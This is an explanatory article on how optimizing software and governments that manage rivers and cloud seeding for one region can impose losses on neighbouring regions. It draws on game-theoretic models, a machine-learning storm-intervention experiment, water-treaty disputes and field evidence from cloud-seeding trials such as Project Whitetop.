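# AI agents that manage water and weather for one region when neighbouring regions bear the losses

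## Regions that share water and software that optimizes for one of them

Neighbouring regions share water because they lie along the same rivers and draw rain from the same moving air. Governments and water companies manage both for local benefit. They build dams on the rivers, and since the 1940s some have seeded clouds by releasing fine particles, usually silver iodide, to make more of a cloud's water fall as rain or snow. Computers now do part of this work. Some of it is optimization, in which a program searches for the action that makes a chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. If that quantity covers only one region, the program may select actions that help that region but harm its neighbours.

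A computer experiment on heavy rain shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, looked for small changes to the atmosphere that would weaken a coming downpour. They took the 219 events worldwide in 2022 that passed their threshold for extreme rain and drew a box around each, reaching two degrees of latitude and longitude to every side (about 440 kilometres from north to south). GenCast, a machine-learning weather model, forecast the rain with and without a change to temperature and wind twelve hours earlier. The program chose the change by working to reduce one number, the average rain forecast for the box:

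L = (1/|R|) × Σ P(x), summed over the grid points x inside the box R

Here P(x) is the rain forecast at point x over twelve hours, and |R| is the number of points in the box. Points outside the box have no weight.

The method cut forecast rain in the box by an average of 85 percent at its strongest setting and 31 percent at its weakest. In the cases that Ueyama and colleagues mapped, rain increased in the neighbouring regions. They treat this as part of the evidence that the intervention is physically realistic, since moisture diverted from one place can reasonably be expected to fall in another. An older technique, designed to fool forecasting models, removed almost all the rain in the box, in some cases without affecting neighbouring regions, and they judge that result unrealistic.

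It is hard to say how much the neighbours were affected. Ueyama and colleagues measured changes outside the target region after the optimization, but they averaged them over the rest of the globe, so a flood in the next province would barely change the average. Their error measures also ignore sign, so added rain and lost rain count the same. They altered only forecasts, not actual weather, and have left a test in a conventional physics-based model to future work.

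### The basic terms

A *regional agent* is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions to benefit one region. A program like this one would be a regional agent if it were used to benefit the people inside the box. An agent's *local objective* is the quantity it maximizes or minimizes when it counts only its own region, which here is the average rain in the box. A *joint objective* counts the results for all affected regions, by default as their sum. A *spillover* is a loss or gain that one region's action causes in another, such as the change in rain next door.

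Measuring a spillover requires a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the action. In the experiment the baseline was easy to get, because GenCast could produce both the undisturbed forecast and the altered one. But the baseline was still a forecast, and a neighbour who disputed the effect of a real intervention might reasonably object to one produced by the acting region's own software.

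Water in a river or an aquifer is usually a *common-pool resource*, because it is hard to keep others from using it and each unit one user takes leaves less for the rest. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, and the standard worry about common-pool resources is that their equilibrium may be good for no one. If every user expects the others to drain the pool, each may do best by draining it faster, although all would have done better with restraint.

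Some regional agents follow fixed rules and others learn. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. At each step it observes the *state*, a description of the current situation (often only part of it), picks an *action* and receives a *reward*. It learns a *policy*, a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, a simulated water plant with four controllers that each open or close one valve. Each controller observes how much water is left and how much it has delivered so far, and its reward is the water that reaches its own sector, such as farming or industry. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and refills at a constant rate. Together,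 four open valves draw 0.1 units per step, so without the refill they would empty the plant in five steps of a run that can last 1,000.

The designers of such a system also decide whose reward counts. In the simulated plant, each controller maximizes its own expected reward over time plus α times the rewards of the controllers connected to it, with later rewards discounted. Its objective is purely local at α = 0, while at α = 1 it gives its neighbours' rewards the same weight as its own, so the controllers have a joint objective if they are all connected. The learning method works with either value, and nothing in it would make a controller at α = 0 start taking its neighbours' rewards into account.

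### Three meanings of "one region's gain is another's loss"

People use this phrase for situations that differ a good deal, and a single number helps to tell them apart. The *spillover coefficient*, s, is the loss to the neighbour per unit of gross gain to the acting region, where "gross" means before the acting region subtracts the cost of the action. If the acting region gains G and pays a cost c, the two regions taken together change by

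G × (1 − s) − c

In a pure transfer, s is 1. The acting region receives, say, a hundred units of water that would otherwise have reached its neighbour, and a unit is worth the same in both places. If moving the water costs nothing, the two regions' gains and losses sum to zero however much is moved, so the situation is strictly zero-sum. In practice somebody pays for the aircraft, the pumps or the dam, and the two regions together lose that amount.

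Water is often worth more in one place than in another. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit is worth 5 to a city and 2 to a farming district. If the city is upstream and diverts 100 units, it gains 500 and the farmers lose 200, so s is 0.4 and the pair is better off by 300. If the farmers are upstream and divert 100 units from the city, they gain 200 and the city loses 500, so s is 2.5 and the pair is worse off by 300. River gauges would show the same one-for-one transfer in both cases. An agent with a local objective would divert the water in both cases, because its own region gains each time.

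Some actions take more from the neighbour than they give the acting region. A reservoir in a hot valley might hold back 100 units of water and lose 20 to evaporation before anyone can use them. The acting region gains 80 and the neighbour loses 100, so if a unit is worth the same in both regions, s is 1.25. Bad timing can do similar harm even when hardly any water is lost. A dam that stores the spring flow and releases it in winter to generate electricity may deliver nearly all of it to the neighbour, but after the planting season, so annual totals at the border would not show the harm.

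Of these cases, only the pure transfer without costs is zero-sum, apart from the coincidence in which c equals G × (1 − s). In a zero-sum situation, every agreement that improves one region's position worsens the other's, so the regions can only bargain over shares. The upstream city, by contrast, could take the farmers' water and pay them 300, which would still leave the city ahead by 200 and the farmers by 100. Such a *transfer payment* compensates a region for a loss or for restraint. In the hot valley, the regions could share the 20 units that would otherwise evaporate if they agreed to store less water there.

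An optimizer that maximizes the regions' combined benefit would choose the city's diversion whether or not the city paid compensation, because it considers only the total and not how that total is divided. A farmer who loses water and receives nothing may still object, even though the optimizer counted the farm's losses.

The coefficient can also be negative, meaning that the neighbour gains too. According to GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, states in both the lower and upper basins of the Colorado River pay for cloud seeding in the upper basin and expect more water to flow downstream. In 2023 a federal agency gave the Southern Nevada Water Authority $2.4 million for seeding in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming. The extra water may not arrive, but the payments make sense only if the funders expect to share the gain. If seeding works,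 it could also lead to disputes, since researchers told GAO that communities may want to claim the water from seeding they paid for.

In the experiment with the box, even the sign of s depends on the day. Rain pushed out of a flooded district may flood the next one or end a drought there, and the optimizer's instructions are the same in either case.

### A river and the air above it

Spillovers between regions are easier to study in rivers than in weather, because the direction of flow is rarely in doubt. UN-Water, the United Nations' coordinating body for water, estimates that 313 rivers and lakes span two or more countries, and that rivers crossing borders carry 60 percent of the world's freshwater flows.

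Engineers can also measure the flow. The US Geological Survey (USGS) typically records the water level at its gauges every 15 minutes. USGS's *How Streamflow is Measured* describes how hydrographers convert these levels into estimates of flow. They measure the actual flow from time to time, work out how it relates to the water level, and apply that relation to every recorded level. The relation often changes, so they have to keep checking it. With one gauge above a dam and another below it, a downstream region can see fairly well how much water the dam held back. The region can only estimate what the river would have carried without the dam, because that depends on evaporation, tributaries and farmers' pumps, but it can measure many of the terms in that estimate.

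Unlike streams, which follow the land's topography, atmospheric water follows winds and differences in pressure, as the Global Commission on the Economics of Water's *The hydrological cycle as a global common good* points out. About 45 percent of the rain that falls on land comes from water that evaporated from land, and much of it crosses borders on the way. Brazil receives moisture from the Atlantic, recycles it through the Amazon forest and passes it downwind to its neighbours. Some of the rain in South America started as evaporation in West Africa. The commission uses the word *precipitationshed* for all the land and sea whose evaporation feeds a place's rain. For major rivers such as the Colorado and the Danube, this area stretches well beyond the river basin.

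Researchers model these flows because they can't measure them directly. *Reconciled tracked atmospheric water flows at the country and subcontinental-ocean scale* adjusts modelled moisture flows between countries until the yearly totals match separate estimates of each country's rain and evaporation. The size of the corrections gives some idea of the error. Corrections to national rainfall totals reached 275 percent in the worst case, although the average adjustment to the flow between a pair of countries was about 0.07 percent. Even a perfect map of this kind would describe typical years. It could show whose land a country's rain tends to come from, but not where the water from one seeded cloud would otherwise have fallen.

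That last question is one of *attribution*, establishing how much of an observed change a particular action caused, and it is much harder to answer for weather than for rivers. A rain gauge cannot measure how much rain would have fallen without seeding, and natural rainfall varies so much that a modest effect is hard to detect. Researchers can compare seeded clouds with unseeded ones over many storms, but this is slow and expensive. One stakeholder told GAO that unseeded areas for comparison are getting harder to find as seeding expands. If that is right, researchers will have a worse baseline just as more regional agents start to act.

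Instruments are even sparser outside the *target area*, the area where an intervention is meant to change rain or snow. GAO found that the extent and even the direction of *downwind effects*, changes in rain or snow outside the target area, are unclear. Records of who seeded where do not help much either. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) examined a sample of the reports that US operators must file and estimated that 32 percent of the initial reports lacked the required map and another 36 percent had an incomplete one.

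Rivers and weather probably also give regions different incentives. An upstream region stays upstream, so its downstream neighbour cannot retaliate by diverting water and has to respond with money, law or threats. Wind direction can change, so a region that takes rain from its neighbour this week may be exposed to the same loss next week, which could give it a reason for restraint. That reason is weaker where prevailing winds keep one region downwind most of the time.

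### Where software already takes part

Seeding operators use numerical weather forecasts and radar-analysis programs to plan their flights and judge the results, so software already influences when and where they seed. Dam operators use forecasts and optimization models to schedule releases. The main advantage of newer machine-learning forecasters is speed. Ueyama and colleagues needed 8.4 seconds per event to compute an intervention, which is fast enough to try many options before a storm arrives. In most of this work people still set the objective, and many of them answer to a single state, utility or water district. The planning systems differ in how much they leave the operator to decide.

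Evidence on what happens when several such agents share the same water has to come from three places. Cloud-seeding research studies real clouds, but the effects are small and very hard to measure. Disputes over shared rivers show how governments behave when the losses are large and the flow is measurable, though most of these disputes don't involve learning software. Experiments with learning agents show how such software behaves in simulated worlds, where the experimenter sets the spillover and so knows it exactly.

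## How separate optimizers make each other worse off

Two regions and a little algebra are enough to show how the harm arises. Region A chooses an effort x, say the hours its aircraft spend seeding clouds, and region B chooses an effort y. A receives

10x − x² − 10s·y

The first term is A's gross gain, 10 for each unit of effort. The second is the cost of that effort, which rises steeply because A uses its best opportunities first. The third is A's loss from B's effort, which equals B's gross gain, 10y, multiplied by the spillover coefficient s. B's payoff has the same form, with x and y swapped.

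A controls only x. An extra unit of effort brings in 10 and adds about 2x to the cost, so A does best at x = 5, where the two are equal. The coefficient s doesn't affect this choice, because A's choice doesn't change how much B does. B is in the same position and also picks 5. Each region then gets 25 − 50s.

A planner with a joint objective would count the damage of 10s that each unit of effort causes next door, and would stop adding effort where 10 − 10s equals 2x. If s is at most 1, this gives x = 5(1 − s) and a payoff of 25(1 − s)² per region. If s is greater than 1, the best joint effort is zero.

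| s | Effort, separate | Payoff per region, separate | Effort, joint | Payoff per region, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 35 | 6 | 36 |
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −15 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | −25 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two payoffs is 25s² per region, so it grows with the square of the spillover. At s = 0.2 the gap is 1, which may be too small to justify a treaty. At s = 0.8 it is 16. Once s passes 0.5, the separate payoffs are negative, and both regions would be better off without the technology. At s = 1 the regions take the same amount of water from each other, and each loses 25.

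When s is negative, the regions do too little rather than too much. Each region's effort helps its neighbour, but neither collects anything for that help, so they stop at 5 when 6 would be better for both. A cap on seeding that helps when s is positive therefore does harm when s is negative. A can't tell which case it is in from its own accounts, which show a gross gain of 50 and a cost of 25 in every row of the table.

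The result that s drops out of A's choice depends on the assumption that harms simply add up. In a common pool such as an aquifer, B's pumping also changes how much A gets from its next unit of effort, so separate optimization could do more damage than the table suggests.

### Why restraint between equals can last

Suppose s = 0.8 and the two regions agree to an effort of 1 each. If B goes back to 5 while A stays at 1, B gets 17 and A gets −31. B gains 16 in any single year by breaking the agreement, whatever A does, so a one-year agreement would probably fail.

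Over many years, A can respond by going back to 5 as well. B then collects 17 once and −15 in every later year, instead of 1 every year. By breaking the agreement, B gains 16 now and loses 16 in each year that follows, so it benefits only if it values each year at less than half the year before. A's threat is believable because 5 is the best effort level for A anyway. But A has to notice what B is doing, and the patchy seeding reports that GAO examined suggest this is difficult.

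### When only one region can do harm

Many spillovers run in one direction. Suppose A is upstream, so that A's effort harms B at s = 0.8 and B's effort has no effect on A. Both still choose an effort of 5, which gives A a payoff of 25 and B a payoff of −15. If A cuts its effort to 1, A's payoff falls by 16 to 9, and B's rises by 32 to 17. Any payment from B to A between 16 and 32 would therefore leave both better off, and a payment of 24 would give each a gain of 8.

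It makes sense to stop cutting effort at 1. When effort falls from 5 to 4, A loses only 1 and B gains 8. When it falls from 2 to 1, A loses 7, which is still less than the 8 B gains. If the last unit were cut, A would lose 9, which is more than B would gain.

All this assumes that A is entitled to do as it likes. If B had a right to the undisturbed river, A would start from zero effort and have to buy permission to do more. A gains 9 from its first unit of effort and B loses 8, so A would pay B between 8 and 9 for that unit. Under either rule, effort ends at 1 and their payoffs add up to 26, but B ends with at least 25 if it holds the right and at most 1 if A does. B's government may therefore care about little except who holds the right.

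This independence from the starting rights is the Coase theorem. Patel and Ramachandran (2019), in *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality*, apply it to an upstream polluter and a downstream neighbour. They choose bargaining over a tax because often no institution above the two states could collect one. In their model the polluter pays partly in kind, by releasing extra water for every unit it uses. The theorem requires that neither side has private information, and they argue that jointly run monitoring stations could supply the facts about flow and pollution. That seems reasonable for a river but doubtful for rain, since a region that can't tell whether s is 0.8 or −0.2 doesn't know whether to pay its neighbour to do less or to do more.

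*The cost of non-cooperation in river basin management* (Tilmant, Kinzelbach and Goor, 2011) gives some evidence of how much real basins stand to gain. For the Nile and the Zambezi, it compares a computer run that gave irrigation priority with one that sent water to its most productive uses. Upstream water is worth a good deal for generating electricity, and water that evaporates from irrigated fields never reaches the turbines below. The difference between the two runs was a few percent of the value of the energy in average years and could be substantial in dry ones. This is a lower bound, because the method ignores money already spent on construction. The gains from a bargain thus seem to be largest in dry years, which are probably also when an upstream government finds it hardest to let water go.

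### What a downstream region can threaten

The threat that kept the two equals cooperating doesn't work for B here, because A's payoff stays at 25 whether B raises its effort or cuts it to zero.

If B is already paying A, it can put pressure on A by stopping. Say B pays 24 at the end of each year in which A held back. A has no reason to cheat, since it would give up 24 to gain 16. B might be tempted not to pay, which would save it 24 once but lose it 8 in every later year, because A would go back to 5. B keeps paying only if it values each year at least three-quarters as much as the year before, so this arrangement takes more patience than the one between equals. B must also be able to afford the payments.

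The other possibility is to bring in a different issue. Suppose B controls a port that A's exporters use, and B's port policy harms A exactly as A's diversions harm B. If the two issues are handled separately, one side has no threat to make in each. If A and B negotiate them together, they face something close to the two-way game, in which each side gives up 16, receives 32 and can retaliate. Pham Do, Dinar and McKinney (2011) build their linked games this way in *Can issue linkage help mitigate externalities and enhance cooperation?*, by adding the payoffs of separate games. The best issues to link are those where opposite sides have the advantage, because countries can then trade concessions in kind and make believable threats against cheating.

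Governments link water to other issues less often than theory might suggest. Pham Do and colleagues cite a review of 145 water treaties, of which 58 percent had no link to any other issue. Another 30 percent were linked to money, and 12 percent to land, political concessions or something else.

How states link a dispute to other issues seems to depend on their relative power. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, studied agreements on whaling, the ozone layer and pollution of the Rhine. States that harm each other tend to rely on reciprocity within the one issue, but when the harm runs one way, they tend to bring in other issues. Victims stronger than the state causing the harm use sanctions, and weaker ones offer rewards. Mitchell and Keilbach set out to explain the form of these agreements, not their success, and they note the political scientist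 Thomas Bernauer's finding that the Rhine agreement had only a small effect on France's behaviour.

The Rio Grande is a current case in which the downstream party is strong. A 1944 treaty requires Mexico to send the United States 1.75 million acre-feet of water every five years (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The treaty also links the Rio Grande to the Colorado, from which the United States must let 1.5 million acre-feet a year flow into Mexico, according to Supply Chain Dive. But when Mexico's deliveries fell behind, President Trump used trade as leverage. On 8 December 2025 he threatened an additional 5 percent tariff unless Mexico released water immediately, according to Reuters' *Trump threatens Mexico with 5% tariff increase over water dispute* (2025). Within days the two governments agreed that Mexico would deliver a further 202,000 acre-feet, Zerpa (2025) reported for Bloomberg.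 The pressure continued into 2026. Castillo's *Condiciona EU el T-MEC a que México le entregue agua* (2026) quotes the US trade representative telling senators in July that Trump would find it hard to renew the North American trade agreement if Mexico did not cooperate on water, among other things.

By late October 2026 Mexico had delivered about 431 million cubic metres (350,000 acre-feet) of water to the US, which met the annual minimum despite extreme drought, according to El Imparcial's *México cumple con la entrega mínima anual de agua del Río Bravo* (2026). *Mexico Meets Minimum Annual Water Delivery to the US Despite Extreme Drought* (Sánchez Jiménez, 2026) reports that the US agriculture secretary confirmed the figure and kept pressing for repayment of the older debt.

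Given the timing, the tariff threat probably had some effect in December. It is harder to say how much water Mexico would have released without it, and the old debt was still unsettled ten months later. Linking water to trade also exposes exporters with no connection to the river to the consequences of a dry year, which the simple model leaves out. A program that controls only valves or seeding flights cannot threaten tariffs or offer a port, so linking issues is a job for the governments that run such programs.

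### When the party that wants most sets the level for everyone

In the examples so far, each region chooses its own effort, but some interventions produce a single result that everyone has to live with. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman considered one of these, a sunshade of reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. Its direct cost might be around eight billion dollars a year, so a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone. Weitzman called this a *free-driver* problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which everyone leaves a costly job to others and too little gets done.

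In his model, each nation has a preferred level of cooling and can add to the total at no cost, but no nation can reduce it. Suppose five nations of equal population want 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units. Even if the first four add nothing, the fifth will add cooling until the total reaches 10, so all five get the level preferred by the nation that wants the most.

Weitzman measures the damage by giving every unit of excess a penalty λ and every unit of shortfall a penalty 1 − λ. He suggests λ = 3/4, which makes a unit of excess three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. In the example, the five nations' penalties add up to 23.25 at a level of 10 and 4.75 with no cooling. The total is lowest, at 4.25, at a level of 2. Voting would lead to that level if any increase needed three-quarters of the votes and any decrease needed only one-quarter. Four of the five nations would support going from 0 to 2,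 but only three would support going from 2 to 3, and only one would vote to go back down.

The match between the vote and the best level depends on all nations having the same two penalties, which Weitzman calls a very strong assumption. He also concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive, because binding international votes have very few precedents.

He also assumes that others can't undo the action, and says the outcome would be undefined if they could do so freely. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) disputes the assumption, arguing that a country opposed to the cooling could cancel it within about five years by deliberately letting more methane, a strong greenhouse gas, leak from its gas production, and that both sides could end up worse off than at the start. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) likewise lets nations counteract one another when each sets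 its own level. If that is realistic, the party that wants the most cooling faces a damaging contest instead of simply getting its way.

Ordinary cloud seeding is cheap enough for a single state to pay for, as the free-driver model assumes, but otherwise fits that model badly. Seeding in one valley doesn't determine rainfall in the next, and operators can only seed clouds that already hold water, so even a region that wants more seeding soon runs out of opportunities. The region that wants the most seeding does the most, and its neighbours receive whatever spills over, as in the two-region model but with more regions.

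A single large storm would be a better fit, because it has one track and one strength. If a method like the one Ueyama and colleagues tried on forecasts worked on real storms at low cost, a coastal city afraid of flooding could weaken a storm for everyone, including inland farmers counting on the rain. If the farmers could not strengthen it again, the city would be a free driver. If several regions could steer the storm, each might push the rain towards the next, and they may never reach a point where all of them would stop. This would be closer to Weitzman's undefined outcome, and it would favour whoever acted last.

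### What a more capable optimizer changes

In the two-region model, a better optimizer finds x = 5 sooner. At s = 0.8, this makes both regions worse off. Each region gets −3 if two weaker agents both stop at an effort of 3, but −15 if two better ones reach 5. Each increase from 3 towards 5 raises the acting region's payoff if the other region's effort doesn't change, so each operator would see its own software improving.

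Greater capability can also lower the cost of effort. If better planning halves the cost to x²/2, each agent doubles its effort to 10. At s = 0.8, the payoff from optimizing separately falls from −15 to −30, while the joint optimum rises from 1 to 2. The same improvement would help separate agents if s were below 0.5. Whether better tools help the pair therefore depends on the spillover, which the tools don't measure unless they are instructed to.

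A wider search is probably the larger worry, because it can change s itself. Suppose one way of running a dam earns its owner 25 and costs the neighbour 10, and a more complicated one earns 26 and costs the neighbour 40. An engineer comparing a handful of schedules might never find the second. A program that compares millions will find it and choose it because it earns 1 more. A wider search can also find ways around rules that cover only part of the harm. If a treaty fixes only the yearly volume at the border, a thorough optimizer may deliver all of it outside the planting season.

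None of this changes the incentive, which comes from the payoffs. A charge of 8 per unit of effort would lower A's best choice at s = 0.8 from 5 to 1, and a good optimizer would find the new answer just as easily.

More capable agents might do better by other means, such as by recognizing that they will meet again or by communicating. The simulated water plant gives a little evidence on this. Pretorius and colleagues trained its four valve controllers with several learning methods that differed in what the controllers could observe and tell each other. Controllers that could learn to send messages tended to cooperate more, so the incentive isn't the only thing that matters. Most of the systems still settled into an inefficient equilibrium. One method, NeurComm, reached a stable equilibrium in which cooperating was best for each controller as well as for the whole plant, using a reward that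 gave weight to the neighbours' water.

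## What cloud seeding does to rainfall in the target area and downwind

The two-region model takes the spillover coefficient as known. For cloud seeding, researchers have to estimate it from field measurements of how much rain or snow seeding adds in the target area and how precipitation changes downwind. The gain in the target area is uncertain, and the effect downwind is much more uncertain.

### How seeding turns cloud water into rain or snow

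Most cloud droplets are too small to fall. A raindrop contains about as much water as a million of them, and many clouds pass overhead without producing rain. Cloud seeding is meant to turn droplets into raindrops faster.

The usual method works on *supercooled* water, droplets that stay liquid below 0 °C. Pure droplets can stay liquid almost to −40 °C because ice needs a particle to form on, and few natural particles work just below freezing. Silver iodide has a crystal structure close to that of ice and works from roughly −5 °C downwards. Once an ice crystal has formed, it grows by taking water from the droplets around it. Water molecules escape less easily from ice than from liquid, so at −10 °C, air that is just saturated for a droplet holds about 10 percent more vapour than saturation for ice requires. The crystal takes up the surplus, and the droplets evaporate and replace it, until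 the crystal is heavy enough to fall. It may collect more droplets as it falls, and it reaches the ground as rain if the lower air is warm.

Swiss researchers now use seeding to study this process for its own sake. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* describes their CLOUDLAB project, in which a drone burns a flare inside a layer of supercooled winter cloud and instruments one to four kilometres downwind record how the cloud changes.

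Seeding may also make the cloud bigger. Freezing releases heat, which makes the air more buoyant, so a summer cloud may grow taller and draw in more moist air from below. Any extra rain would then come partly from vapour that had not yet condensed.

Clouds warmer than freezing need a different material. Their droplets tend to be of similar size and fall at similar speeds, so they seldom collide. Salt particles attract water and form larger droplets, which fall faster and sweep up the small ones. *Critical assessment of hygroscopic seeding of convective clouds for rainfall enhancement* describes a South African trial that tested this on 127 storms. Researchers seeded 62 of them, chosen at random, with flares that produce salt particles about half a micrometre across. Chambers, Beare and colleagues write in *Nudging a Pseudo-Science Towards a Science* that nobody has shown that salt seeding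 works in practice in convective clouds, the heaped clouds that form in rising warm air.

All these methods depend on existing clouds, because the particles add no water; an aircraft may release only about 100 grams of silver iodide in a flight. Seeding is therefore least useful in a drought, when suitable clouds are scarce and demand for it is probably highest.

### How much it adds

The best evidence that seeding can work comes from SNOWIE, an experiment over the mountains of Idaho in early 2017. An aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, releasing silver iodide into supercooled cloud. Radar then showed lines of snow in a matching zigzag pattern, drifting downwind. In *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding*, French, Friedrich and colleagues (2018) traced the process from the release of the particles to the growth of ice crystals and snowfall on the mountains. Because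 natural snowfall doesn't form zigzags, the team could compare seeded and unseeded parts of the same cloud at the same time, which is rarely possible in this field.

The amounts were small. In the team's 2020 paper, which covers three of the seeded clouds, snow gauges recorded an extra 0.05 to 0.3 millimetres as the lines passed over. Over the whole area, each cloud produced about 100 to 275 acre-feet of water (120,000 to 340,000 cubic metres). The team could measure this because little or no natural snow was falling. In a heavy storm, natural snow would have hidden the lines, so the three cases are of little use for estimating how much a whole winter of seeding adds.

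Estimates of how much cloud seeding increases precipitation vary widely. The studies reviewed in GAO's 2024 assessment put the increase at 0 to 20 percent. Geerts (2022) considers the physical basis for seeding winter mountain clouds well established, but describes the size of the effect as a remaining challenge on which researchers are "finally on track" to offer guidance. A six-year randomized trial in Wyoming estimated a small gain that could have been due to chance. The wider evaluation of that programme estimated gains of 5 to 15 percent in snowfall but only 0.4 to 3.7 percent in streamflow. Much of this difference arises because many storms aren't suitable for seeding.

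Bigger budgets have not settled whether seeding works either. Rangno's (2025) *Cloud Seeding History*, subtitled "How we fooled ourselves about the effectiveness of cloud seeding," calls the Colorado River Basin Pilot Project of 1970–75 the most ambitious and expensive randomized trial of mountain seeding in US history. The project had up to 87 recording gauges for a target area of about 3,100 square kilometres. The evidence is weaker still for other kinds of cloud. *Approaches to Observe Anthropogenic Aerosol-Cloud Interactions* judges the results of decades of weather modification inconclusive, including those of long-running experiments in Israel.

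### How much water seeding could take from a neighbour

When accused of stealing rain from areas downwind, seeding companies and their supporters often argue that storms turn only a small share of the passing moisture into rain, so a little more rain in one place leaves nearly all of the moisture for the next.

DeFelice, Golden and colleagues (2014), in *Extra area effects of cloud seeding*, use an estimate that the moisture crossing Texas in an average year would cover the state to a depth of 7,788 millimetres, of which 720 millimetres, about 9 percent, falls as rain or snow. If seeding raised that by a tenth, another 72 millimetres would fall. If evaporation is left out, the air leaving Texas would then carry 6,996 millimetres instead of 7,068, or 1 percent less. A neighbour of the same size that also receives 9 percent of the moisture passing over it would lose about 9 percent of those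 72 millimetres, or 7 millimetres, so s would be about 0.09.

But this calculation counts only one neighbour. The next region downwind would lose about 6 millimetres, and five such regions in a row would together lose 38 percent of what Texas gained. With enough regions in the row, and no new moisture entering the air, the losses would add up to the full 72 millimetres. The calculation therefore shows that each neighbour's loss should be small, but not that the total loss is. In reality, some of the missing rain would have fallen on the sea, where its loss would affect few people, and some of the extra rain in Texas would evaporate and become available again.

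The calculation also treats the moisture as well mixed, but seeding mostly draws on water that has already condensed. In the typical storm DeFelice and colleagues describe, 40 percent of the moisture is cloud water and ice that stays in the air, and seeding brings down one-fortieth of that water and ice. A cloud that would have rained ten kilometres past the boundary may rain earlier instead, in which case a nearby district could lose nearly all that the target gains. Mountains reduce this risk because air sinks and warms on the far side of a ridge, so much of the leftover cloud water would have evaporated anyway.

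### How a downwind area could gain, or lose by other routes

Seeding material drifts beyond the target area. In *The Extra-Area Effect in 71 Cloud Seeding Operations during Winters of 2008–14*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) cite Wyoming measurements of high concentrations of ice-forming particles 100 kilometres downwind of the generators, more than two hours after seeding. If those particles meet another supercooled cloud, they may seed it too.

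Seeded clouds also move, so a cloud that lasts longer because of seeding would bring rain to places the seeding operator did not intend to help. In two Texas programmes that DeFelice and colleagues review, between a quarter and a third of the rain from seeded clouds fell outside the target area within eight hours.

Cloud seeding could reduce rainfall elsewhere by shading the ground, an effect that has little to do with the amount of water in the air. A tall thundercloud spreads out at the top into a sheet of ice cloud called an anvil, which can drift for hundreds of miles. Neyman, in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* (1979), quotes two meteorologists who observed that in Florida the shade of a single anvil often eliminates the smaller clouds over a sizeable part of the peninsula. Where sunlight on the ground drives afternoon showers, the anvil from a seeded cloud could suppress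 rain far away, in whichever direction the upper winds blow.

Using too much silver iodide, called overseeding, can also reduce rainfall. If a cloud already has plenty of natural ice, the extra crystals compete for the same water, and fewer grow large enough to fall. Rainfall would drop first in the target area, and then downwind if the particles travelled.

### Whitetop and the Arizona trials

The best-known evidence for a loss comes from Project Whitetop, which the meteorologist Roscoe Braham and a group at the University of Chicago ran in southern Missouri in the summers of 1960 to 1964. Braham's *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* describes how they tried to keep human judgement out of the comparison. Two statisticians prepared a sealed envelope for every day of the season, with an instruction to seed or not to seed. Each morning the team used weather-balloon data to decide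 whether the day was suitable. If it was, they chose where the aircraft would fly and then opened the envelope. This produced 102 days with seeding and 96 without. On seeded days three light aircraft released 2.7 kilograms of silver iodide an hour along a 30-mile line, a much heavier dose than earlier experiments had used.

Less rain fell on the seeded days, even in the target area. Statisticians at Berkeley, led by Jerzy Neyman, then examined rainfall in rings around the target, out to 180 miles, as two members of the group, Dawkins and Scott, describe in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*. Their first count, from 127 rain stations, showed 19 percent less rain on seeded days over about 100,000 square miles. A fuller count, from 174 gauges, showed 21 percent less. Neyman's group calculated that if seeding had no effect, chance would produce a decrease at least this large about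 once in 15 trials. The experimenters had hoped for more rain, though, and if increases of the same size are counted too, the figure is about once in eight.

The group also divided the days by wind direction. On days when the winds aloft matched the project's plan, Dawkins and Scott found no significant change in any ring. On the other days the losses ranged from 43 to 63 percent.

Braham did not accept that seeding had caused losses on this scale. Meteorologists had no theory to explain an effect at such distances, let alone upwind. Much of the apparent effect could be chance, since the team's comparison areas had also been drier on seeded days. Braham also objected to the division by wind. The project had used its wind criteria only to pick days with suitable clouds, so it was a mistake to treat them as a hypothesis about when seeding would work.

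Neyman replied that the facts should come before the theory, and that drifting anvils were at least one intelligible mechanism. This reasonably answered the objection about distance, but the Berkeley group had also found strong evidence against a simple reading of its own figures. Among the days with large losses, the seeded days were already hotter and less cloudy than the unseeded ones from the preceding midnight, about ten hours before the aircraft were due to start. The rain deficit had also begun by early morning, and it was largest far upwind.

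Seeding can't have caused a shortage of rain that began before seeding did. Neyman concluded that something must have gone wrong with the randomization and that any conclusion from Whitetop called for "extreme caution". He pointed out that field staff held the envelopes and that the pilots were likely to know when big storms were approaching. Braham answered that in every case the team had made all its other decisions before learning whether to seed. If so, the seeded days may have been drier by chance. Neyman allowed for that possibility, and it would explain the dry mornings just as well. Either way, at least part of the 21 percent has nothing to do with seeding, and nobody can say how much of it seeding caused.

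The project's own analysis suggests that the effect of seeding may have depended on cloud height. On days when the tallest clouds reached between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, rainfall in the target area was 68 to 100 percent higher with seeding. On days with taller clouds, which brought most of the region's summer rain, rainfall was much lower with seeding. The team suspected overseeding, because many Missouri clouds already had ample natural ice. But the team chose these height categories after seeing the data, so the pattern is more a hypothesis to test than a result.

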